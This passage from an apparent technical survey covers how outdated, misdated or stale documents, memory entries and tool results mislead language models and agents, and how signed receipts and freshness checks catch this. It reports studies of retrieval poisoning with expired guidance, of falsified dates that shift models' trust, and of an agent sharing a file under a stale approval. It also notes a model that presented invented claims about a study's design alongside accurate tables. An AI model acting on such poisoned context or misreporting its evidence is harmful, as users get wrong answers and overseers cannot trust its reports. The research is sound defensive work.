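N is the number of questions the model answers correctly on its own, and W is how many of those it no longer answers correctly after seeing the outdated guidance.

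On medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 of 53 correct answers (30%) and Qwen2.5-7B lost 19 of 51 (37%). When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their training, the losses rose to 35 (66%) and 38 (75%). The higher rates partly measure instruction-following, but developers often give agents similar instructions to trust retrieved text over memory.

Even without such an instruction, falsely calling the old guidance "most current" raised Qwen's poisoning rate from 37% to 61%, though Llama's rose only from 30% to 34%.

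The rate at which outdated guidance overturned correct answers varied widely by subject. When told to follow the document, Llama-3.1-70B had both the highest and the lowest rates among four open models, at 91% in medicine and 17% in software. GPT-5.5 did about as badly in medicine, where outdated guidance overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers (89%). Its rates in the other three subjects were between 11% and 26%, but those samples were small.

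When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current medical guidance instead, six open models gave the current answer to at least 86 of 87 questions, and none of their correct answers became wrong. The losses above therefore don't come from documents confusing the models in general. The models followed whichever document they received, which works well only if someone has already removed the expired ones.

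### One document, two evaluation dates

The poisoning test can't isolate the effect of a date, because the old and new documents also differ in what they recommend. For each of 50 reversals with a known changeover date, Ahmed and colleagues therefore used two prompts with the same old document, question and two answer options. One prompt set the evaluation date (the date the question is about) before the changeover, when the old answer was right, and the other set it afterwards.

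The applicability gap measures how much the model's answers change:

G = R(valid) − R(expired)

R is the share of cases in which the model gives the old answer. The gap is 1 for a model that always switches at the right time and 0 for a model that ignores the date. In two further versions of the prompt, the researchers added a validity boundary, a sentence or small table stating when the old guidance stopped applying.

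| Model | Dates only | Boundary in prose | Boundary in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of 50 cases and Llama-70B in 7. With a boundary, Qwen-72B switched in all 50 cases in both the prose and table formats, while Llama-70B switched in 47 with prose and 50 with a table. The smaller models improved much less, even though the boundary left them only two dates to compare.

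The gaps for the small models with dates alone may be noise, because changing an irrelevant date can also change a model's answers. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) varied only the current date in the system prompt and tested nine models on multiple-choice questions that had nothing to do with time. Accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points between the best and worst dates of 2024, and no date was consistently better. In similar tests, *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) found that switching between two plausible dates changed whether the answer was correct for a median of 6.6% of test items. The gaps of 0.12 and 0.14 for the large models are small but probably real, since their confidence intervals exclude zero.

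As with the 2015 legal memo on *Chevron*, the dates alone don't reveal that the guidance has changed, so this result doesn't show that the models can't reason about dates. The model has to know about the change from training, and models often don't know about recent changes. Without any document, Qwen-7B gave the current answer for only 61% of the recent medical reversals, compared with 97% of long-settled ones. The boundary supplies the missing fact, so the model only has to compare two dates.

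Evidence from inside the two large models fits this explanation. Ahmed and colleagues identified attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that carried the effect of the evaluation date to the answer. The same heads contributed when the models compared two ordinary dates or checked a number against a threshold. Apparently, a boundary lets a model use a general comparison skill that a date alone does not trigger.

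A model may still follow a document that it identifies as old. When asked separately to judge each piece of guidance, Llama-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations "superseded". Yet when the prompt told it to follow the document, it gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions that it could answer correctly without one. Its labels were unreliable, though, since it also marked 39 of the 87 current recommendations "superseded".

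### Boundaries inside real documents

The task is about as easy as it can get when a sentence states the boundary beside one line of guidance. Real laws also state what they replace and from when, but among many other clauses. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built 3,050 questions from 644 Bangladeshi customs documents. The documents mix Bangla with English and mostly give dates in two calendars. Nine recent models answered the questions with and without the relevant documents.

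Even with the right documents in the prompt, the best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 68.5%. It scored 86.6% on questions about a single customs document but 75.3% on questions where it had to work out which of several versions applied on a given date.

Scores were lowest when the prompt also contained a confident statement of the wrong version, such as an old rule pasted in by a user. No model exceeded 27.6%, even though the correct documents were in the same prompt. The scoring was strict, since an answer earned full credit only if its meaning and all its dates were right. Still, if a formatter has access to the effective date, printing it beside the value would be better than relying on the model to find it in the text.

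### Filtering by date before the model reads

A retrieval system can use dates itself, by ranking newer documents higher so that the model sees fewer expired ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results, on sets of one current and two outdated documents. It scored each document as follows:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question. Recency is the document's year, scaled so that the oldest document in the index gets 0 and the newest gets 1. The last term is a small bonus for wording about one version replacing another.

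Suppose a current document has a similarity of 0.80 and a recency of 1, and an outdated one has 0.85 and 0.4. Ignoring the bonus, the current document scores higher, 0.90 to 0.625. If someone has swapped the two dates, the outdated document scores higher, 0.925 to 0.60.

With accurate dates, re-ranking lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but the rates stayed above 50%. Without dates, the results ranged from 4.0 points better to 1.1 points worse, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four subjects, so it did worse than a search that ignored dates.

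A date can be wrong even if no one falsified it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a search filter that has to exclude anything written after a cutoff date. The `page_age` field in its search results gives a page's original publication date, but the page may contain text added later. The filter therefore has a language model judge each page by its content instead of that date. The same mismatch would cause a re-ranker to treat a recently corrected page as old.

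Language models that rank documents can also give dates too much weight. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to passages and had seven older models, including GPT-4o, rank them by relevance. One passage moved by 95 places out of 100. In a second test, four open models chose between passages that people had judged equally relevant. Dating the model's preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025 reversed up to 25% of the choices on average.

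Some of that movement may be noise. In the ranking test, the passages initially ranked highest had the oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have brought newer dates into the top ten. In the pair test, some preferences were probably weak enough for any added text to reverse them.

### Swapping the retrieval dates of two page versions

The experiments so far concern the date of a document or of a question. A retrieval date is different, because fetching an old page today doesn't make its contents newer. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, tested whether models account for this. They gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page, each with a source date (the time of the edit that produced that version) and a retrieval date. Then they swapped the two retrieval dates and changed nothing else.

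One of their examples asks which team the ice-hockey player Jordan Harris plays for, as of 16 July 2025:

| Page version | Team listed | Source date | Retrieval date before the swap | Retrieval date after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Columbus Blue Jackets | 30 August 2024 | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Newer | Boston Bruins | 8 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

To answer correctly, a model can work through these steps:

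1. Both versions existed by 16 July 2025, so neither comes from after the date in the question.
2. The newer version has the later source date, 8 July 2025, so it is the best evidence for that day.
3. It lists the Boston Bruins, and it also lists the Columbus Blue Jackets among Harris's former teams.
4. The retrieval dates don't affect any of these steps, so the answer is the Boston Bruins both before and after the swap.

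A model could also take the shortcut of choosing the version whose retrieval date matches the date in the question. This gives Boston, which happens to be right, before the swap and Columbus after it.

Across 595 pages, the swap lowered accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Phi-4 from 51.0% to 3.7%. The share of answers that matched the older version rose by nearly as much, so most of the drop came from models choosing the wrong version rather than wording the right answer differently.

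Memorized facts about real players and teams can't explain the result, because the loss was even larger, at 92.2 to 95.7 points, on 128 invented records, such as one about a fictional company that moves its headquarters. These records were very short and had no equivalent of the list of former teams, which may have made the shortcut more likely.

### Instructions to ignore the date

The standard prompt already included definitions of both dates and a warning that a fetch can happen after an edit. Oh and colleagues then tried stronger wording on 128 other pages. In one version, they told the models not to use the retrieval date to choose between sources. In another, they explained that both texts were archived copies, and that fetching an older one later did not make it replace a newer one. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap.

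| Model | Standard prompt | Told to ignore retrieval dates | Told the copies are archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% → 27% | 66% → 24% | 67% → 24% |
| Phi-4 | 49% → 7% | 48% → 5% | 50% → 4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 63% → 16% | 65% → 17% | 67% → 9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 67% → 27% | 72% → 34% | 70% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73% → 21% | 74% → 23% | 75% → 22% |

Neither instruction removed the effect, and the explanation about archived copies made it larger for Mistral. Renaming the field or moving it below the text didn't remove it either. In a related test, dates that the prompt described as purely administrative and irrelevant to freshness also changed answers. A clear field name and a careful definition are therefore not enough to prevent the effect in these models.

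### Which retrieval dates cause trouble

The swap still lowered scores by 31.6 to 53.1 points when the question gave its date as "January 16, 2025" and the page versions kept the numerical format, so the models weren't simply matching identical strings of characters. Scores for four of the five models also fell by 28.2 to 38.9 points when neither retrieval date matched the question's date but the older version's was closer (one day after it, versus seven for the other version). Qwen2.5-7B showed no clear change in that test.

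Retrieval dates did little harm when they were far from the date in question. When both were months later, swapping them changed accuracy by less than 3 points for questions about the later version. However, an agent that answers questions about today will usually have retrieval dates close to today.

An agent might download an old mirror of a page today after caching a newer version yesterday. The outdated copy then has the retrieval date that matches the question. Oh and colleagues tested this arrangement on 497 pages. All five models scored 29.0 to 39.6 points lower when the older version had the matching date than when the newer version did.

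Cached copies are common. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked commercial search agents about roughly 90 homepages that change often. With Anthropic's fetch tool, 65% of answers came from copies more than an hour old and 7% from copies more than a week old. The researchers read these ages from the `retrieved_at` field, which evidently gives the time of the original download for cached pages, though Anthropic's documentation does not specify this. The services from OpenAI, xAI and Google returned no retrieval time in these tests. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often an agent receives two versions of the same page, which the swap requires.

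### Reasoning and the newest models

Letting a model reason before it answers can reduce the loss from the swap, but does not do so reliably. Qwen3.5-35B lost 11.1 points with reasoning on and 30.1 points under the same settings with reasoning off. Of two other models that always reasoned in these tests, Ministral-3-14B lost 13.1 points and Nemotron-3-Nano lost 51.8.

Changing the dates barely affected GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both released in 2026. On the 128 Wikipedia pages, their accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero. Without the pages, they answered at most 22% of the questions correctly, so they weren't relying on memory.

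On the invented records, both models scored 100% at high effort with either assignment of dates. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points after the swap, mostly because the scoring accepted only the short answer with nothing added. Of its 256 responses after the swap, 220 matched the correct answer exactly and another 35 contained it with extra words. Of those 35, 21 also mentioned the old answer, which could confuse a user but is a different error from choosing the old answer.

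The confusion is therefore mainly a problem for developers who use smaller or older models, often because those are cheaper or run on their own machines. Oh and colleagues had no version of either of the two newest models without reasoning, so these results can't show whether reasoning is why those models do better.

### The cost of showing a retrieval date at all

The swap tests use dates that the researchers chose, but Oh and colleagues also showed the five open-weight models the real retrieval date, 11 October 2026. That date was the same for both versions of each page and fell 178 to 755 days after the date in the question. Accuracy was 3.5 to 15.2 percentage points lower than when the researchers left out the retrieval dates and shortened the explanation of the fields. The difference was statistically significant for three of the five models.

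Some of the drop in accuracy seems to come from giving the model an extra field and a longer explanation to read, whatever the field contains. Writing "unknown" in the date field lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.6 points. Replacing "unknown" with the real date lowered it by another 2.3 to 6.6 points, but this further drop was not significant for any model, so the date itself may not be the cause.

This is a reason to leave out the retrieval date when it can't help answer the question, as in these tests, where the page's edit history determined the answer. But the retrieval date may be the only clue to the age of a live stock level or sensor reading, and leaving it out in those cases would be worse.

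### Why one date did too little and another too much

The two main studies are compatible because their dates gave the model different information. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, the evaluation date mattered to the answer, but a model could use it only if it had information about when the guidance had changed. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, the retrieval date was irrelevant, but it was easy to match with the question, and the prompt offered two answers to choose between. As with source names, a weak cue has more influence when a model must choose between two competing items. Whether a timestamp helps or harms therefore depends on which date it gives and whether the tool result states what that date implies.

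This gives developers a reason to print the date when an item starts or stops being valid, wherever the tool knows it. It is another reason to put a shared retrieval date at the top of the result, where it can't lead the model to prefer one item over another.

When a search returns two versions of the same record, code can often choose between them. Oh and colleagues tested this with questions about the earlier of two dates. A program removed versions from after the date in question and gave the model the latest one left. Accuracy was 15.0 to 30.9 points higher than when the models received both versions without retrieval dates. The program needs a way to identify the two texts as versions of one page, and it may discard a later edit that corrects a mistake about the past. A tool could instead keep both versions and mark the older one "replaced on 8 July 2025". This label resembles the boundaries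 that worked well for Qwen-72B and Llama-70B, but neither study tested such a label with competing versions.

Both studies tested question answering, not full agents. The models received prepared text in a single prompt and could not search again, open the live page or ask which date the user meant. An agent with these abilities might notice that a page is old and fetch a newer one. It might also collect several copies of a page over a long task, each with its own retrieval date, creating the kind of conflict that misled the open-weight models.

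## Tests of agents that rely on old tool results

An agent that can fetch a newer tool result still has to notice that it needs one. For example, a traveller might ask at nine in the morning whether a train is on time, then ask again at noon. The agent can repeat the morning's result, which is still in the conversation, or call the tool again. A timestamp shows that the result is three hours old, but the model has to judge whether that is too old to rely on.

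### When to call the tool again

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compares models' decisions with people's. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. Each conversation ends with a question that an earlier tool result could answer if the result is still true. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, which differ only in how long the user waits before asking that question. The table gives the average waits.

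| How fast the information changes | Short wait | Medium wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly, such as tax brackets (29 scenarios) | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately, such as hotel availability (25 scenarios) | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Quickly, such as stock market orders (22 scenarios) | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged whether the agent should answer each version directly or call the tool. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which people clearly agreed, out of 5,592. They scored 18 models by the normalized alignment rate:

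NAR = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP and FN count the cases where people wanted a new call and the model did or didn't make one. TN and FP count the cases where people wanted a direct answer and the model did or didn't give one. If a model makes 80 of 100 wanted calls and gives 100 of 200 wanted direct answers, its rate is the average of 80% and 50%, or 65%. A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random.

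Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, which is unsurprising because the model then can't tell the three versions of a conversation apart. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. For most models, timestamps increased the number of tool calls both where people wanted them and where they didn't.

The models rarely seemed to take time into account. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from Qwen3 models contained a timestamp. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when similar amounts of time had passed, so they may have been roughly estimating elapsed time from the number of messages.

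The study measures how well models agree with people, who can be wrong about whether a fact has changed. Someone who pays for each tool call might also want fewer calls. But the researchers had removed the disputed cases, which should have made the task easier. The models tested, such as o3 and GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

### Stating the elapsed time or its consequence

Cheng and colleagues had the harness calculate the elapsed time for the model, adding a phrase such as "2 minutes passed" beside the timestamp. Most models did not improve, and the few that did gained only 1 to 4 percentage points. The arithmetic was apparently not the main difficulty. A model also needs information about how quickly facts such as hotel availability or tax brackets change.

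A general reminder in the prompt to be aware of the elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules for when to call a tool again substantially improved o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models.

Further training worked much better. The researchers trained five open-weight models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, to prefer the choices people had made. They trained the models on 50 scenarios and tested them on 26 others, and all five improved greatly. Models can therefore learn this judgement and apply it to new kinds of information, at least in conversations of the same style. But many developers can't retrain the model they use.

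Another option is to state what the elapsed time implies. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models as assistants whose users return to an old conversation. In one example, the user has booked a medical check-up for 6 May and been told to fast beforehand. On 5 June, the user asks how to plan the evening. The agents reliably checked the date with a clock tool and often noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but many still advised the user to prepare for it.

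Putting the current date in the prompt reduced this error. Adding a line with both dates and a statement that the appointment had passed eliminated it. Like the validity boundaries that Ahmed and colleagues tested, this line gives the model a conclusion that it would otherwise have to work out itself.

However, agents that stopped treating the appointment as upcoming often assumed that the user had attended it, though there was no evidence of this in the record. A better line would be "The appointment date has passed, and there is no record of whether the user attended."

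### A freshness label on an approval

Relying on an old result can do more harm when an agent acts on it than when the agent only uses it to answer a question. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReplayBench, which tests whether agents act on genuine tool results that do not apply to the current task. In one test, GPT-5.5 had to check that a file was approved for sharing and then share it, but the approval it received was for a different file. The researchers varied the approval's age and whether GPT-5.5 could see fields giving the approval's age and version. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 shared the wrong file.

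| Age of the approval | Freshness fields hidden | Freshness fields shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Intermediate | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Very stale | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The fields seem to have helped only when the approval was very old, and ten runs are too few to establish even that. With 6 errors in 10 runs, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 31% and 83%. If the fields made no difference, all four correct runs with a very old approval would still fall in the labelled group about 4% of the time. The test with a very old approval was also only one of three comparisons, all with one model in one scenario.

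The experiment is also limited as a test of timestamps. Even the fresh approval was for the wrong file, so marking it as fresh gave the model no reason to reject it. The experiment does not show how well a model would handle an expired approval for the right file.

Showing an age worked less well than also telling the model directly that the earlier authorisation was no longer in force. With that statement added, the error rate fell to 20%, again in a small sample. In one of the failures, the model's response did not mention the revocation.

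Zhi and colleagues also tested checks in the software that carries out the agent's actions. One check ties each result to a version of the record it describes and blocks an action if the record has since changed. GPT-5.5 still attempted the wrong action in 80 to 100% of runs, depending on the test, but the software blocked every attempt without blocking any legitimate action. Two other checks, including one that binds each result to the call that produced it, also prevented every wrong outcome.

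These tests were also small, but there is better reason to trust the checks than the model's response to a label, because code that compares two version numbers gives the same answer every time. The checks can still fail if the version numbers are wrong or a developer forgets to apply them to some action.

When the result belonged to another task, the average error rate also varied widely by model, from 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the file-sharing scenario, Qwen3.8-Max never acted on an approval for a different file, but it always acted on a stale approval for the right one. Of the 24 combinations of eight models and three agent frameworks, 22 failed every run of that stale-approval test.

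### Correcting the old text

Software can also repair an outdated result before the model reads it again. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a shop's settings and finds that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent relies on the old result and answers that shipping is not free.

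The researchers tested this situation with 40 questions. The agent read a file containing an altered fact, and the test program restored the original fact immediately afterwards, but the altered text stayed in the agent's context. The table gives the number of correct answers under four treatments.

| Treatment | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 20 | 15 | 24 |
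| Notice that the file changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent must view the exact change before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Software updates or removes the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Much like a timestamp, the notice shows that the text may be out of date but leaves the model to act on that. The models could have read the file again but often didn't. Even after seeing the exact change, they sometimes gave the old answer.

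The software, called Concord, replaced the old text when the change was small. For larger changes, it removed the text and made the agent reread the file. It used 46% fewer tokens than the treatment that showed each change.

Concord's perfect score depended on detecting every change, which was easy because all edits in the test went through a tool it monitored. With a remote database, it would have to check for updates at intervals or receive notifications, and it could miss a change between checks. Liu and colleagues also designed both the software and the test.

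### Old facts in an agent's memory

Many agents save facts in a memory store and search it in later conversations. If the store contains both "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and the later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", a question about Sagan's current team matches both equally well. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) collected 892 real facts that had changed and used 468 for the final tests. An ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions.

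Murshed then compared two memory systems that returned the same first result for every question. One also returned older versions of the fact. Without dates, Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly when it saw only the current version and 32.7% when it saw the older ones too. When the results included the year of each statement, it scored 98.3% in both cases. With the older versions present, adding years raised GLM-4.6's accuracy from 68.4% to 95.7%.

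A plain date helped so much because the model only had to pick the latest version. In TicToc, the conversation contained no newer version, and the model had to judge whether one might exist. Murshed's dates were also accurate, and the latest statement was always the current one.

A memory system may record that a fact is outdated without passing that information to the model. Graphiti, one of the systems Murshed tested, marks replaced facts as invalid, but its default search does not use the marks. In a test of 150 facts, the default search ranked the current version first 34.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the search used the marks.

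In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 300 scenarios. In half of the scenarios, the prompt contained only an outdated stored value, and the models used it 92 to 100% of the time. Because the prompt gave them little other information, this mainly shows that the models did not treat the value as possibly outdated.

In the other half, the prompt also contained the current value from an authoritative source. The three larger models ignored a plain outdated note. But dating the note later than the current value increased the models' reliance on it by an average of 15 to 56 percentage points. The effect was strongest in the two largest models, which were also good at reading the dates. A false date only one day newer than the current value's date was enough to cause the effect.

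The researchers compared two repairs. Labeling each item with its source and date raised accuracy from 37–49% to 72–95%, depending on the model. Removing the outdated item before the model saw it raised accuracy to 95–100%, but this requires correctly identifying the outdated item first. The models were small and read fixed prompts instead of calling real tools.

Some facts become outdated because of events that nobody could predict when setting an expiry date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. An assistant planning the user's commute should take the injury into account, even though the user never retracted the earlier statement.

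The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, with three questions for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall accuracy of the language models tested, at 55.2%. The table separates Gemini's results by question and by whether the new information was about the same fact (such as a new home address) or a related one (such as the injury).

| Question | Same fact | Related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
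| Assumes that the old fact still holds | 30% | 14% |
| Asks for advice that depends on the new fact | 71% | 55% |

The model usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but went along with the same fact when the user's request assumed it. Retrieving the new information did not solve this. In one memory system, LightMem, 99% of answers to requests that assumed the outdated fact were wrong even when the search had found the new evidence. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found a similar gap in tool-using agents. In 55 cases, the retrieved memory contained the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

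Chao and colleagues built a memory system that finds the stored facts affected by new information and marks them as stale. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. It was much better at rejecting false assumptions than at giving suitable advice, where it scored only 32% and 43%. Because the system uses a language model to identify stale facts, it can make mistakes that a fixed expiry rule would not, but a fixed rule could not detect that a broken leg affects a cycling commute.

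### Fresh at the decision, out of date at the action

A tool result can be current when an agent makes a decision but outdated by the time someone acts on the decision. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) describes an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces that work at a substation will cut power to the restaurant's district from 19:50. The choice was right at 13:05, and no search at that time could have found the announcement.

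The age of the evidence at the time of the action is the sum of two gaps. The freshness gap, F, runs from the last check of the evidence to the decision, and the execution gap, A, runs from the decision to the action. If a fact changes at a constant average rate λ, the probability that it still holds at the action is:

P = e^(−λ(F + A))

Suppose a fact changes on average once every ten days, so λ is 0.1 per day, and the action happens three days after the decision. If the evidence is a day old at the decision, the probability that the fact hasn't changed by the time of the action is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Checking the fact again at the moment of the decision raises this to e^(−0.3), or 74%. That is the maximum, because F, the age of the evidence at the decision, can't be less than zero. Only information that arrives after the decision can reduce the remaining risk.

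In the researchers' tests, agents with perfect evidence but no later news made the right decision 36 to 50% of the time. Those figures follow from how the researchers built the tests, because they are the shares of decisions that later events did not affect. A more informative result comes from one set of 128 decisions, in which models changed their choice in 91 to 100% of cases once they received the decisive news.

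Some models also changed choices that they should have kept. When the only related news was harmless, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all 64 choices, but Qwen3-235B kept 40.6% and Ministral 8B kept 18.8%. The latter two abandoned every plan that was due to begin after the reported disruption ended. They reacted to the announcement without checking when it applied. Code can make that check if the notice states its start and end times. The decisions and news were all invented, and real notices are often less precise.

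The execution gap can also last only a few seconds. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that a web page can change while a browser agent is deciding what to click. As a remedy, it tests a check for relevant changes immediately before the agent acts.

### Which duties belong in software

A timestamp is enough for a model to pick the latest of several dated versions of a fact, provided the dates are reliable and refer to the fact itself. It also lets the agent answer "on time as of 09:00" instead of "on time", so the user can see how old the information is even if the agent misjudges whether to check again.

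Software should decide whether a result is recent enough to use when an outdated one could trigger a payment, a deletion or the release of a private file. It can refuse results older than a set limit, compare the record's current version with the one the agent read, and fetch the value again just before the action. Some services already enforce such limits. *ContractBench* (2026) tests agents with results such as signed web links, which a later call rejects after a fixed time.

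The formula above gives a starting point for setting an age limit. If a developer accepts a risk r that the fact has changed, the maximum age is:

T = −ln(1 − r) / λ

For a fact that changes on average every ten days and a risk of 5%, the limit T is about 12 hours. If the action is three days away, a check made at the time of the decision will be too old by then, so the software has to check again closer to the action. In practice, facts often change in bursts. The developer should shorten the limit when a mistake would be serious.

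An expiry rule must also cover cases where the tool can't fetch a new value. If the software deletes the old result, the agent may report that no value exists. When the agent is answering a question, the software can return "last known value, from 09:00; refresh failed at 12:00", and the agent can pass that on. When the agent is making a payment, the software should block the payment.

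## Checking each claim against the recorded tool result

Even with a well-labelled tool result, a model can write that 36 employees matched a search when the result gives 63. Software can catch this error in the finished answer if it has saved the tool result and a record of which part of the result each claim relies on.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, distinguishes a citation, which the model only asserts, from a receipt, which a third party can check against a stored file. While Sánchez was preparing the paper with Claude Fable 5, the model presented accurate tables from the result files alongside three invented statements about the study's design, all in the same confident tone. Checking only the numbers would have missed the invented statements, so each claim needs its own check.

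### The procedure

1. The harness runs the tool and stores the full result with an identifier and the time.
2. The model writes its answer and attaches a pointer to each claim, consisting of the result's identifier and the exact words the claim relies on.
3. Software looks up the identifier and rejects the claim if no such result exists.
4. Software searches the stored result for the quoted words, then compares any number or name in the claim with them.
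5. Software checks that the evidence is recent enough for that kind of fact.
6. A model or a person judges whether the quoted words imply the claim.

Steps 3 to 5 need no language model. Suppose the harness stored the staff search from the earlier example as "call_7" an hour ago, and the developer accepts searches up to a day old. An agent makes three claims, each with a pointer to the words "63 found" in that result:

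| Check | "The search matched 63 profiles" | "The search matched 36 profiles" | "We have 63 experts in battery recycling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| call_7 exists | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| It contains "63 found" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The numbers agree | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The search is less than a day old | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The words imply the claim | Pass | Fail | Fail: a match shows only that an employee listed the skill |

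Software could correct the miscopied claim by inserting the stored number. The overstated claim needs new wording, such as "63 employees list battery recycling as a skill". The date check would pass Dana Birch's 14-month-old job title because it uses the date of the search, which is recent. For job titles, the software should check the source date instead.

These checks protect only the text they cover. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), an agent can't mark a step as complete unless its pointers lead to real entries in the record of the tool call. A separate model call then writes the reply to the user, and the system checks the reply's format but not all of its claims.

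### Signed receipts

In Basu's system, NabaOS, the harness creates a receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts such as the senders of emails, and hashes of the input and output (short codes that change if the text changes). The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened.

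The model labels each claim by type, and the software uses the label to choose a check. A claim taken directly from a tool result must match the count and facts in the receipt. For an inference, the receipt must contain the premises. For a claim that nothing was found, the receipt must show zero results. If the model cites an outside source, the agent must have fetched it. The software flags anything else as ungrounded. An inference such as "Alice seems worried about the deadline" can stay in the answer, labeled as an inference.

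Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated answers in four languages, two thirds of which contained a deliberately inserted error.

| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

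Basu reports an overall rate of 91%, although these six rates average 87% and each type of error was equally common. The system wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers. A simpler method, which measured how similar each claim was in meaning to the tool output, caught 52% of the errors and wrongly flagged 18% of the correct answers. Real errors may be subtler than inserted ones, so both methods could catch a smaller share of them in practice.

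The receipt format that Basu prints also has a gap, because the signature covers the hash of the output but not the result count or the extracted facts. A developer who copies the format should sign those fields too, or recompute them from the stored output.

A receipt can be valid while the data behind it is wrong. Of the claims that Basu's system rated "fully verified", 98.7% were correct, and most of the others were wrong because the tool output was wrong. *RSure-Agent* (2026), a system for analysing satellite and aerial images, addresses this by checking each tool result before the agent uses it. Programs check the required fields, coordinates and numbers, and then a model judges whether the image supports the result. This works only when the verifier can see the original evidence, and many tools don't return it.

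### Tying a claim to the run that produced it

Software can also combine genuine records incorrectly, for example by attaching evidence from Monday's run to a claim from Friday's. The citation and the log would each pass if checked separately. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a receipt that records the claim's exact position in the answer, the source passage, the source's version and every step of the run up to the answer. A combined hash links these parts.

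The researchers tried 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a receipt to another claim or run, and the software caught 1,275. The full method caught 99% of receipts moved to another claim, compared with 18% for a citation and a separate log. Giving the citation and the log the same run number raised the 18% only to 23%. In a separate test with changing documents, the software rejected 99.5% of outdated passages. Since the researchers made the substitutions deliberately, these rates don't show how often such mix-ups happen in real systems.

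The receipt shows that the evidence belongs to the claim, but not that it supports the claim. In another test, the software rejected all 144 altered records but accepted all 16 claims that shared enough words with a passage that did not support them. Its basic support rule accepts a claim if at least half of the claim's words appear in the passage, so "The drug did not reduce deaths" would count as support for "The drug did reduce deaths". The method also relies on the program that logs the run, so a false log entry would get a valid receipt.

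### Stating how the evidence supports the claim

The checker's job is easier if the model states how it got from the evidence to the claim. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions about images using seven tools, including text recognition, web search and a calculator. For every sentence of its answer, the model names a tool call, copies the supporting words exactly and chooses one of three relations:

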